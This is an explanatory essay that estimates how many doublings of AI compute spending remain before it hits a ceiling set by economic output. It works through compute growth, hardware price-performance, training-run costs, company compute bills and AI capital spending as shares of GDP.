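# Counting the doublings left in AI compute spending before it reaches a ceiling set by economic output

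## Growth rates, doublings and shares of output

The amount of arithmetic used to train the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models has grown about four- to fivefold a year. Chips get cheaper much more slowly, and developers have covered the gap by spending more. Spending on AI computing has therefore grown far faster than economic output and takes up a rising share of it. That share can't pass 100%, and whoever is paying would presumably stop well before then.

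The present share of output and an assumed ceiling determine how many doublings are left, and the share's growth rate determines how many years they would take. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) makes a version of this calculation from three numbers: how fast the cost of the largest experiments grows, what the largest one costs now, and the most that anyone could spend on one. Nearly all the difficulty is in estimating these numbers and defining exactly what each one measures.

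### Compute, training runs and output

Compute is short for computing power (Lohn and Musser, *AI and Compute*, 2022). For a training run, it means the number of arithmetic operations performed, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that chips perform). For a chip or a data centre, it means the number of operations it can perform per second. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that training AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and that training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, took 3.1 × 10²³, roughly 660,000 times as much. Training compute doesn't measure how efficiently the operations are used, so a better algorithm that produces the same model with half the FLOP is recorded as using half the compute.

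A frontier training run is the final training of one of the most compute-intensive models of its time. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) counts the top ten models, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* counts the top five. This choice seems to matter little, since the cost trend is similar with the top three, five, ten or twenty. Counting only the final run matters more, because a company also pays for earlier experiments, synthetic data and models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs behind its released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate 22.6% and 12.3%. Spending on final runs and spending on all research and development compute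 can therefore differ by a factor of ten, or a little over three doublings, so a ceiling calculated for one doesn't apply to the other.

Getting from FLOP to dollars takes one equation, which Denain and Wu write out:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and the factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Their chip, Nvidia's H800, peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. They assume utilisation of 15–35% for the main phase of training and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of GPT-3's size would need about 350,000 chip-hours and cost about $700,000. Hardware progress affects the cost through the peak speed and the hourly price, so a chip that is twice as fast and rents for twice as much leaves the cost unchanged.

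Output is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. It is usually measured for a country by gross domestic product (GDP), which the IMF's *Measuring GDP* defines as the monetary value of the final goods and services produced there in a given period. Counting only final goods avoids double counting, so the flour in a loaf of bread isn't counted separately from the bread. A company's purchase of machinery is also final spending, but rented chip time seems more like the flour, an input to other products. Compute's share of output is a year's spending on compute divided by that year's output. It is safest to read this share as a ratio rather than as a portion of GDP, because some of the compute spending may not count toward GDP.

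The treatment of inflation and the choice of exchange rate can both distort the ratio. Spending and output must be in the same kind of dollars, either current prices ("nominal") or prices adjusted for inflation ("real"). When countries' outputs are added together, the world total is smaller at market exchange rates than at purchasing-power rates, which correct for things like haircuts and rents being cheaper in poorer countries. The IMF puts the gap between the two rates at two- to fourfold for most emerging economies. Market rates seem the better choice here, since chips are not discounted in poorer countries nearly as much as haircuts are.

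### From growth factors to doublings

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by a fixed fraction each year, and the time it takes to double is then constant, as Bartlett (1978), in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, sets out. The number of doublings in a year is the base-2 logarithm of the yearly growth factor, meaning the power to which one must raise 2 to get that factor. Fourfold growth is 2 × 2, so two doublings a year, or one every six months. Fivefold growth is 2.32 doublings a year, one every 5.2 months. An economy that grows 3% a year manages 0.04 doublings a year and needs about 23 years for a whole one. (Dividing 70 by the percentage, the familiar shortcut, works for the economy and fails for AI: at 300% a year, which is fourfold growth, it gives under three months where the answer is six.)

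The same conversion works on past growth. Training compute doubled 19.3 times in just under eight years, from AlexNet to GPT-3. That is 2.5 doublings a year, or growth of about 5.7-fold a year. The line that Epoch AI fits through models since 2010 rises more slowly, by 4.4-fold a year, and is a better guide to the trend than two landmark models.

Doublings are base-2 logarithms, so they add when growth factors multiply. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, calculates spending growth from approximately historical figures. Compute that doubles every six months grows 16-fold in two years. Chip efficiency doubles once in that time, so each dollar buys twice as much compute and spending must rise eightfold, or about 2.8-fold a year. In doublings, that is 4 − 1 = 3 over two years, or 1.5 a year.

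One can subtract doublings per year but not doubling times, and the two are easy to confuse. Carey made this mistake in a footnote. He calculated that compute took 0.97 years to grow tenfold, then used 0.97 as the number of tenfold rises per year. The error is small because 0.97 is so close to 1. His estimate that costs rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years should have been about 1.05 to 1.3 years. If the trend had taken three years per tenfold rise, the same mistake would have made the answer badly wrong.

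### Cheaper chips and extra money

Compute for the largest models can grow because a dollar buys more of it or because someone spends more dollars. The hardware gain is the factor by which the compute a dollar buys increases each year, and spending growth is the factor by which the number of dollars spent increases each year. Yearly compute growth is the product of the two.

Compute spending's share of economic output depends on how much money is spent, not on how much compute it buys. Suppose a company spends $100 million on compute every year while chip performance per dollar doubles every two years, which is about the pace that *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports for graphics processors in machine learning. After ten years, the same $100 million buys 32 times as much compute, and the company's spending as a share of output has shrunk if the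 economy has grown. This kind of growth could continue for as long as chips kept improving, without reaching an economic ceiling. A budget that grows 3% a year in an economy that grows 3% a year also keeps the same share, because the share rises only to the extent that spending grows faster than output.

Some apparent hardware progress, such as longer training runs, should be counted as growth in spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that frontier training times grow 1.4-fold a year. A longer run on the same machine uses up more of the machine's working life, so its amortised cost (the part of the purchase price that one run should bear) rises even if nobody buys a new chip. Faster chips can also mislead. When Epoch AI split the growth of training compute into speed per chip, number of chips and training time, the median estimate for growth in speed per chip was 1.41-fold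 a year. But a more expensive chip can be faster without providing more compute per dollar.

### The formula for years left

Let *s* be the present share, *c* the ceiling and *g* the yearly growth factor of the share, which is spending growth divided by output growth. After *t* years the share is *s* × *g*ᵗ. It reaches the ceiling when

*s* × *g*ᵗ = *c*, or *g*ᵗ = *c* ÷ *s*

and taking base-2 logarithms of both sides gives

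years left = log₂(*c* ÷ *s*) ÷ log₂(*g*)

The top of the fraction is the number of doublings left. The bottom is how many of them each year uses up.

For example, a household might spend 1/64 of its income on one item, with that share doubling every year. If the ceiling is the household's whole income, *c* ÷ *s* is 64, or 2⁶, so six doublings are left. Since *g* is 2, each doubling takes one year, and the share reaches the ceiling in six years.

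| Years from now | Cost as a share of income | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 6 |
| 1 | 3.1% | 5 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 4 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 3 |
| 4 | 25% | 2 |
| 5 | 50% | 1 |
| 6 | 100% | 0 |

After three years, half the time has passed and seven-eighths of income is still free for other things. Bartlett illustrated this with bacteria that double every minute and fill a bottle at noon. At 11:54 the bottle is 1/64 full. Three more bottles would quadruple the bacteria's space and give them two more minutes of growth.

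The household's case also shows that the growth factor needs the most care. If the household would refuse to pay more than a quarter of its income, the ceiling falls by a factor of four and it loses two of its six years. If the present cost is really 1/32 of its income rather than 1/64, it loses one. These large errors have modest effects because both numbers are inside the logarithm in the numerator. The growth factor is in the denominator and has a much larger effect. With the same six doublings to go, a share that triples every year reaches the ceiling in 3.8 years, one that grows by half in about ten, and one that grows by a tenth in about 44.

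To find how many times a year AI compute spending doubles as a share of output, take the annual doublings of compute and subtract those of chip performance per dollar and those of output. In round numbers, compute that grows fourfold a year doubles twice. Chip performance per dollar doubles every two years, which subtracts 0.5, and 3% economic growth makes little difference, subtracting only 0.04. The share then doubles 1.46 times a year, so six doublings take 4.1 years.

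A lasting improvement in the hardware gain changes the denominator of the fraction, while a one-off jump only adds doublings to the numerator. Carey considered a sudden thousandfold fall in the price of compute, beyond the usual trend. That is ten doublings, which at the 2018 pace would have added three to four years before spending reached the ceiling.

The ceiling limits how much can be spent in a year, whereas an oilfield limits the total that can ever be extracted. Bartlett has a separate formula for finite stocks like oilfields, based on total consumption until the stock runs out. AI compute spending could stay at its ceiling indefinitely and keep rising with output, but it could no longer grow faster than output.

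### The premises

The calculation depends on three assumptions: compute keeps growing at about its present rate, hardware gains stay well below that rate, and a ceiling exists and doesn't move quickly.

Continued growth depends on both physical limits and commercial incentives. Epoch AI examined power supply, chip manufacturing, training data and communication delays inside data centres, and concluded that fourfold growth a year was feasible through 2030, but it left open whether anyone would pay for it. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), which models how much a profit-seeking developer of large language models should spend on training, gives some reason for doubt. Under most of its assumptions, compute has grown faster than profit alone would justify. The observed rate fits only if customers' willingness to pay tails off very little as models improve. This result depends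 on an assumption about demand, and companies with patient investors can overspend for years, so it doesn't show that growth will stop. If growth does slow early, the formula gives only an upper bound on how long the trend can last, provided the other two premises hold.

Hardware has improved far more slowly than compute has grown, and the gains have been uneven. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar was nearly flat through mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a yearly figure from either period alone would mislead. The premise that hardware gains are limited would fail outright only if chips improved about as fast as compute grows. Spending would then stop rising as a share of output, and there would be no doublings to count.

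The ceiling is the least certain of the three. It is a guess about how much people would be willing to pay, which depends on what they get. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Fortune (2024) that to spend 1% of GDP on one training run "the capabilities need to be quite good". Epoch AI points out that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI able to replace much of their labour could justify investments in the trillions. It adds that in standard economic models, growth speeds up tenfold or more once machines do most of the work. Faster growth, which enters the formula through *g*, would raise the ceiling in dollars but not as a share of output. Better returns could raise the share. Either would have to happen very fast to delay reaching the ceiling for long. In the household's case, the ceiling would need to double every year to stay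 six doublings away, and it can't, because it is already the whole of income. Carey estimated that continuing the 2018 trend for much more than a decade would have required economic output to grow tenfold or more every year.

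## How much of compute growth is bought with more money

Counted in doublings, higher spending accounts for roughly 70% of the growth in frontier training compute, and better hardware accounts for the rest. This figure comes from subtracting the hardware gain from compute growth, and both rates depend on which models, chips and years are included. Nearly all the measurements come from Epoch AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

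### How fast training compute has grown

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Growth looks a little slower among the ten largest models of any kind. A 2024 Epoch AI study found that it had dropped to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.9. Growth may have slowed because early experiments were small compared with the computers available, so they could grow very quickly until they needed large clusters of their own.

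The 4.2-fold figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems from 2017 that used an unusually large amount of compute for their time. Including them lowers growth since 2018 to 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's reason for excluding them is reasonable, since most of their compute went into simulating games, but the difference shows how much two models can change the trend.

The study also checked the rates against models whose compute Epoch AI had estimated separately. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, fourfold growth implies that the largest model of March 2023 would use 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and fivefold growth implies 3 × 10²⁵. Both rates fit well, since Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, is 2 × 10²⁵.

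Growth since early 2025 is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed models (those that companies don't release for download) are limited from then on. The largest training run known to Epoch AI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. At fourfold growth, the largest run a year later would have used 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The fivefold trend since 2020 is therefore based mostly on older models, and it could have changed in the past eighteen months without anyone outside the companies knowing.

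Some indirect evidence suggests that growth in training compute hasn't slowed much. OpenAI has disclosed the electric power of the data centres it rents, and Epoch AI estimates from this that the company's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025. But much of that computing power serves customers, so it could quadruple without OpenAI's largest training run doing the same. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. If training runs on such sites also got 1.4 times longer each year, the sites would allow training compute to grow about 4.6-fold a year. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of that capacity went to training.

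The supply of chips has grown more slowly. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when sales surged after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total capacity of all chips in use had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will gradually slow towards that rate.

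Fourfold is a sensible round number for frontier training runs because it is close to the 4.2-fold estimate and at the bottom of the interval around the fivefold estimate. For the AI industry as a whole, 2.5-fold is the better figure.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth covers frontier models since 2018. The ranges below run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of 500 resamplings of the data.

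| | Yearly factor | Range | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per chip | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 0.50 |
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 0.76 |
| Training time | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 0.61 |
| Training compute, estimated directly | 4.17 | 3.74–4.62 | 2.06 |

The three factors multiply to about 3.6, less than 4.17, because Epoch AI doesn't have all three numbers for every model. Among models with complete data, the product grows 4.27-fold a year, which isn't significantly different, statistically, from the direct estimate. Chips may also have spent more of their time doing useful arithmetic. This utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year in the 22 models for which Epoch AI had figures, but Epoch AI left it out of the breakdown because 22 models were too few.

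Using more chips accounts for about 40% of the growth in training compute, or nearly half among the top five models. More chips and faster chips made the typical frontier cluster about 2.4 times as powerful each year. That is close to the growth in new chip capacity and to the 2.5-fold annual growth that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports for the leading machines. Most of the gap between fourfold annual growth in training compute and 2.5-fold growth in chip supply seems to come from longer training runs, although the estimates cover different years.

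### Performance per chip and performance per dollar

We can't tell from the table how much of the growth cost extra money, since faster chips may cost more. A chip can also deliver more performance per dollar without getting faster. In the prices Epoch AI uses, Nvidia's H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Adjusted for inflation, a dollar spent on H100s at the end of 2025 bought 25% more performance than in early 2023.

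Over longer periods, chip prices have mostly risen. Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025, delivers about 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016. It also costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so performance per dollar rose about 37-fold. Over those nine years, performance grew about 1.8-fold a year per chip and about 1.5-fold a year per dollar. Measuring the hardware gain by performance per chip therefore leaves out about two and a half doublings of price.

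Performance per chip rises 1.41-fold a year in the breakdown of training compute, while Epoch AI's current estimate of the hardware gain is 1.49-fold. The first figure covers chips in frontier training runs since 2018. The second covers all the AI chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025, and it uses a different measure of performance. Because of these differences, the ratio of the two figures doesn't give a trend in prices or show that chips have been getting cheaper.

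### The hardware gain

To estimate the hardware gain, Epoch AI added up the peak performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter and divided it by the total paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. The calculation covers 24 kinds of chip over the twelve quarters of 2023–2025. Because it is weighted by spending, a popular chip affects the result more than a cheap one that few companies buy. The fitted trend shows performance per dollar rising 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

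Performance per dollar grew 6% a year up to mid-2024 and roughly 100% a year once Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Chips bought in 2024 delivered on average 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more than those bought in 2024. The trend line is steeper than the overall rise from the first quarter to the last, which was 2.5-fold in two and three-quarter years, or about 40% a year.

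A series this short, ending just after buyers moved to a new hardware generation, may well overstate the long-run rate. An earlier Epoch AI calculation used a hardware gain of 35% a year, with an interval of 25% to 47%, and *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* used about 38%. The 49% figure best matches recent purchases, but a rate nearer 40% would be unsurprising over a decade.

**Numerical precision** is one reason estimates differ. A chip can generally perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits, so a move to smaller numbers adds nothing to the 49%. But training compute counts operations regardless of their size, so a developer who moves from 16 to 8 bits could get up to one doubling of FLOP per dollar that the 49% leaves out. *The rising costs of training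 frontier AI models* has a similar gap, since its hardware gain covers only 32-bit arithmetic. These jumps can't continue for long, because the length of an 8-bit number can be halved only three more times before it is a single bit.

**Chip margins** can also produce a one-off gain. Nvidia's customers pay its profit margin, while Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay manufacturing partners a smaller one. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Part of that advantage arises because Epoch AI prices Google's chips near what Google pays for them rather than what an outside buyer would pay. A company that switched from Nvidia's chips to its own could still save money, but it would get that gain only once. If competition cut Nvidia's margins, the measured hardware gain would rise for a few years with no change in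 the technology.

**Memory prices** could have the opposite effect. The prices used to calculate the 49% cover the accelerator card or module, including the memory mounted beside the processor, but not the rest of the server. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* attributes 44% of the cost of a training run to accelerator chips and 29% to other server parts, including ordinary memory. If those other parts become more expensive, they raise the cost of a cluster even if the chips' measured performance per dollar improves. Epoch AI's data also uses one fixed price for nearly every chip and stops at the end of 2025, so it would miss any later rise. If more expensive memory raised the price of a whole cluster by a tenth, spending would have to rise by a tenth to buy the same compute, a one-time loss of 0.14 doublings. For some work, memory matters more than arithmetic, and peak FLOP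 per dollar doesn't capture improvements in memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can move data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips has grown 4.1-fold a year.

By May 2026, according to Epoch AI, rental prices per chip-hour had risen about 30% that year, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying up capacity. For companies that rent chips, a rise of that size cancels about two-thirds of a year's hardware gain.

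### The subtraction

If training compute grows fourfold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much, spending must grow by

4 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 2.7

times a year. In doublings, that is 2 − 0.58 = 1.42 a year, or one every eight and a half months. Spending therefore provides 1.42 of every two doublings, or 71%. At fivefold growth its part is 75%.

| Yearly compute growth | Spending growth if hardware gains 36% | 49% | 66% | Spending doublings a year at 49% |
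|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (new chips, whole industry) | 1.8× | 1.7× | 1.5× | 0.75 |
| 4× (frontier training runs) | 2.9× | 2.7× | 2.4× | 1.42 |
| 5× (frontier language models) | 3.7× | 3.4× | 3.0× | 1.75 |

Uncertainty about compute growth matters more here than uncertainty about hardware. Across the 90% interval for the annual gain in performance per dollar, the spending growth needed to quadruple compute each year ranges only from 2.4-fold to 2.9-fold. In any single year, however, the required growth can vary much more because new chips arrive unevenly. At the 6% gain of 2023 and early 2024, quadrupling compute would have required almost four times the money each year, whereas twice the money was enough when performance per dollar doubled.

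These figures are in constant dollars. In current dollars, Epoch AI estimates the hardware gain at 45%, and spending growth is slightly higher, at nearly 2.8-fold.

For the industry-wide row, the subtraction gives spending growth of 68% a year. That is close to the growth in large cloud companies' capital spending, which Epoch AI puts at about 70% a year. The capital spending figure is a fairly independent check because it comes from company accounts rather than from estimates of chip performance. But it also covers buildings and other equipment, so the match may not be quite as good as it looks.

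The industry's spending on new chips has thus doubled about half as often as the cost of frontier training runs. Applying the frontier rate to the whole industry's spending would roughly halve the estimated number of years left before spending reaches the ceiling.

### Longer runs and the price of a cluster

A 2.7-fold rise in a run's cost doesn't require a cluster that costs 2.7 times as much. If runs also get 1.53 times longer each year, the purchase price need grow only

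2.7 ÷ 1.53 ≈ 1.75

times. Suppose a company buys a $1 billion cluster that loses its value evenly over four years and trains a model on it for three months. The run uses up one-sixteenth of the cluster's life, so its amortised cost is about $63 million. A year later the company buys a $1.75 billion cluster and trains for about four and a half months. The new run costs about $167 million, or 2.7 times as much, and uses four times the compute. The company's annual bill for clusters has risen by only 75%.

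The company has delayed part of the increase in capital spending by using its machines for longer, so the cost of training is a poor measure of how much it must raise from investors.

Measured cluster prices have risen somewhat faster than 1.75-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the hardware cost of leading machines has grown 1.9-fold a year. That fits Epoch AI's finding that training time for language models has grown by a slower 1.4-fold a year since 2020, which would require cluster prices to grow 1.9-fold. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* gets 2.5-fold a year from 40 older estimates, with a 90% interval of 2.1 to 3.0. The data at that time suggested that training runs were lengthening by only 1.2-fold a year, so bigger clusters had to provide more of the growth in compute.

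Longer training runs now supply part of the growth in compute, but Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027. To keep training compute growing fourfold a year after that, companies would have to spend 2.7 times as much on each year's cluster as on the previous year's, up from 1.75 times. If spending kept growing 1.75-fold a year, compute growth would fall to about 2.6-fold.

### Direct estimates of training costs

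*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* skipped the subtraction and estimated directly what each of 41 models released up to the end of 2023 cost. It found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using cloud rental prices instead of purchase prices roughly doubled the costs but gave similar growth, at 2.5-fold a year. Leaving out models trained on Google's chips raised the growth rate to 2.9-fold a year.

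Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard gives a much faster rate, 3.5-fold a year, while its separate page on training costs still gives 2.4. The gap partly reflects the different periods and models covered. For language models since 2020, fivefold compute growth with a 49% hardware gain implies that spending grew 3.4-fold a year, which is close to the dashboard's figure. The 2.4-fold trend starts in 2016 and includes both AlphaGo systems, at $500,000 and $600,000, which were very expensive for 2017 and flatten the trend by raising its starting point. Combined with the 1.38-fold hardware gain that the 2024 study assumed, 2.4-fold cost growth implies that compute grew only 3.3-fold a year, the same rate Epoch AI found for the years since 2018 with the AlphaGo systems included.

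In Epoch AI's list, training compute rose about 24-fold and training cost about 12.5-fold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025. That is 3.9-fold a year for compute and 3.0-fold for cost, which leaves a hardware gain of about 1.3-fold a year. Epoch AI rounds the costs so heavily that annual cost growth could be anywhere from 2.7-fold to 3.3-fold, and two models from different companies are too few to establish a trend. Still, the comparison suggests that 2.7-fold a year is more likely to be too low than too high an estimate of cost growth for the largest runs.

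Spending by the leading companies on all their compute has grown even faster. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists estimates from November 2026 of fourfold growth a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These estimates include the cost of serving customers, so they don't measure training costs directly, but growth this fast makes it hard to argue that frontier developers have already begun to economise.

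The direct estimates and the subtraction together suggest that the cost of frontier runs grows about 2.4- to 3.5-fold a year. The subtraction's 2.7-fold is in the lower half of that range, so it gives a slightly high estimate of the time left.

### Why better algorithms don't enter the subtraction

Better algorithms also let developers do more with a dollar, but this gain does not belong in the calculation of spending growth. Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, with an interval of two- to sixfold, which means that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds every year. Dividing compute growth by both this and the hardware gain would imply that spending changes by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.49 × 3) ≈ 0.9 a year. Training runs would then be getting cheaper, whereas every direct estimate has their cost at least doubling.

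Estimating how much of compute growth comes from higher spending means subtracting hardware gains, which lower the price of each operation, but not algorithmic gains, which change what the operations achieve without changing their price. The fourfold growth counts the operations developers actually paid for after adopting better algorithms. Developers could have used those algorithms to train last year's model for a third of the price, but for their largest models they have instead used them to get more from a bigger budget.

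The same distinction applies to running models. According to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity of the chips grew only 2.6-fold. Users got much more work out of the hardware, but the chips cost the same to buy. Algorithmic progress directly affects how quickly a fixed capability gets cheaper, but it affects frontier spending only through developers' decisions. They might buy less compute because they need less, or more because each operation has become more valuable. So far, compute has kept growing about fourfold a year while algorithms improved.

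## What AI compute costs and what share of output could be the limit

The formula for years left uses a growth rate, the present share of output spent on AI compute, and a ceiling on that share. "The cost of AI compute" can mean the cost of one training run, the price of the machines it runs on, one company's yearly bill, or the world's yearly investment. Worldwide investment is roughly 500 times the cost of a run, a gap of about nine doublings, so picking the wrong cost can change the result more than any disagreement about the ceiling.

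### One run and its cluster

To work out the amortised cost of a run, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* assumes that chips lose value as better ones come out, at a rate that leaves a chip worth 72% of its purchase price after a year. The hardware cost of a run is then approximately

cost per chip = value at the start × (hours of training ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the chip loses value. Suppose a company buys a chip for $30,000 and starts a 90-day run on it a year later. The chip is worth about $21,700 by then, and the run uses up about $1,700 of that. The company has paid 17 times what the run costs, though it still has a chip that can go on to other work.

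For GPT-4, the paper estimates $800 million to buy the hardware and $40 million for the run itself, including electricity. Both figures are old. In Epoch AI's list of models, Grok 4 cost about 12.5 times as much to train as GPT-4, or roughly $500 million in July 2025 if GPT-4's run cost $40 million. If costs have kept growing 2.4- to 3.5-fold a year since then, the most expensive run of late 2026 costs roughly $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion.

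Developers have said little that would confirm this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is about to sell shares to the public, tells investors only that a run may last weeks or months and cost "many millions of dollars", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. That looks too high for OpenAI at least, since Denain and Wu's estimates imply that all its final runs in 2024 cost about $480 million together, though Amodei may have been counting more than the final run.

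The price of the cluster is even harder to update. If it has grown 1.9-fold a year from GPT-4's $800 million in March 2023, it is now about $8 billion. If it has grown 2.5-fold a year, it is about $23 billion. As a rough check, Epoch AI puts the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI built in Memphis, at the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100s. At the H100's 2025 price of $26,000, the chips alone would cost $7.8 billion, and servers and networking would about double that. This probably overstates what xAI paid, because newer chips deliver more performance per dollar, but it suggests that the range is about right.

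Neither cost includes experiments or staff. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* assumed that all the compute behind a model, including failed attempts, was 1.2 to 4 times the compute used in the final run. That range may be too low, because OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research compute in 2024 as on final training runs. However, its research spending also covered work that never led to a released model. For four models the paper examined closely, including GPT-4, researchers' pay and equity made up 29% to 49% of the total development cost. Staff costs aren't compute, so the count excludes them, but developers have to pay them from the same budget.

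### A company's yearly bill

A company's annual compute bill covers everything from experiments and training to serving customers. Media reports put OpenAI's cloud bill at $16 billion for 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

Anthropic spends less on compute than OpenAI, but its spending is growing faster. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, or close to $40 billion at a yearly rate. The total for 2026 will probably be nearer $30 billion, since the company spent about $9 billion in the first half. OpenAI's $50 billion is a calendar-year figure, so the comparable figure for Anthropic is the estimated $30 billion rather than the $40 billion yearly rate.

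Some of the increase at Anthropic comes from higher prices. The company spent $5.0 billion, about half of its third-quarter bill, on computing capacity rented at short notice. Anthropic says such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

Most of Anthropic's compute spending goes to research and internal use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that, of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers, at most $640 million to free users, and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. That last amount is larger than any plausible cost of a single training run. The split is approximate because Anthropic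 doesn't disclose how it divides shared machines between these uses.

### The world's capital spending

The largest of the four costs is companies' annual worldwide spending on AI chips, data centres and the equipment inside them. Epoch AI expected this spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026.

Company accounts make that believable. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion for the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. That is an annual rate of $840 billion, before counting any other company. For 2026 as a whole, the four expect to spend $720–740 billion, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January. The planned total has fallen slightly since July, mainly because Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion when outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

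These accounts include warehouses, delivery vans and ordinary cloud servers, which inflates them as a measure of AI spending, but they may also miss data centres that the companies lease. Soto, Thieu and Allen, economists at the US Federal Reserve, warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026) that this gap could widen as leasing becomes more common. They recommend tracking company accounts alongside official figures for data-centre construction and computer purchases, since each has different gaps.

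Companies have given only vague guidance for 2027 so far. Alphabet, Google's parent, said in October that its capital spending would rise "significantly", as The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reports, and Meta told investors that it planned to invest more heavily in AI. Bank of America thinks the big cloud companies could spend as much as $1.163 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. If the bank is counting the same four companies, that would be about 60% more than in 2026. This is the top of the bank's forecast, not a company plan, though this year's spending has turned out higher than the January plans.

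We need a figure for output to turn these sums into shares. Epoch AI equates $1 trillion with about 3% of US GDP and almost 1% of world output, which implies a US GDP of about $33 trillion. The United States produces a little over a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, so the world total is roughly $120 trillion. A 10% error in that total would change the number of doublings left by only 0.14.

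| Cost | Latest value | Relative to US GDP | Relative to world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frontier run, amortised | $0.5 billion in mid-2025, perhaps $2 billion now | 0.002–0.006% | 0.0004–0.002% |
| The cluster it runs on | $8–23 billion, extrapolated | 0.02–0.07% | 0.007–0.02% |
| OpenAI's compute in 2026 | $50 billion | 0.15% | 0.04% |
| Worldwide AI capital spending, 2026 | near $1 trillion a year | 3% | 0.8% |

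The rows overlap, so adding them up would count the same chips more than once. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and their payments help cloud companies recover what they spent on chips and buildings.

### Why AI's share of US output can be 0.8% or 3%

Published figures for AI investment's share of US output run from about 0.8% to 3%. The 3% figure divides worldwide spending, much of it outside the US, by US output alone. Epoch AI counts 70% of spending on data-centre networking as American, which roughly matches where the big cloud companies build. Applying that share to all AI investment would lower the 3% figure to 2.1%.

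The date of an estimate matters nearly as much, because two articles that use the same method a year apart can appear to disagree. Capital spending at the large cloud companies has been growing about 70% a year, so a figure of 2.1% now would have been about 1.2% a year earlier.

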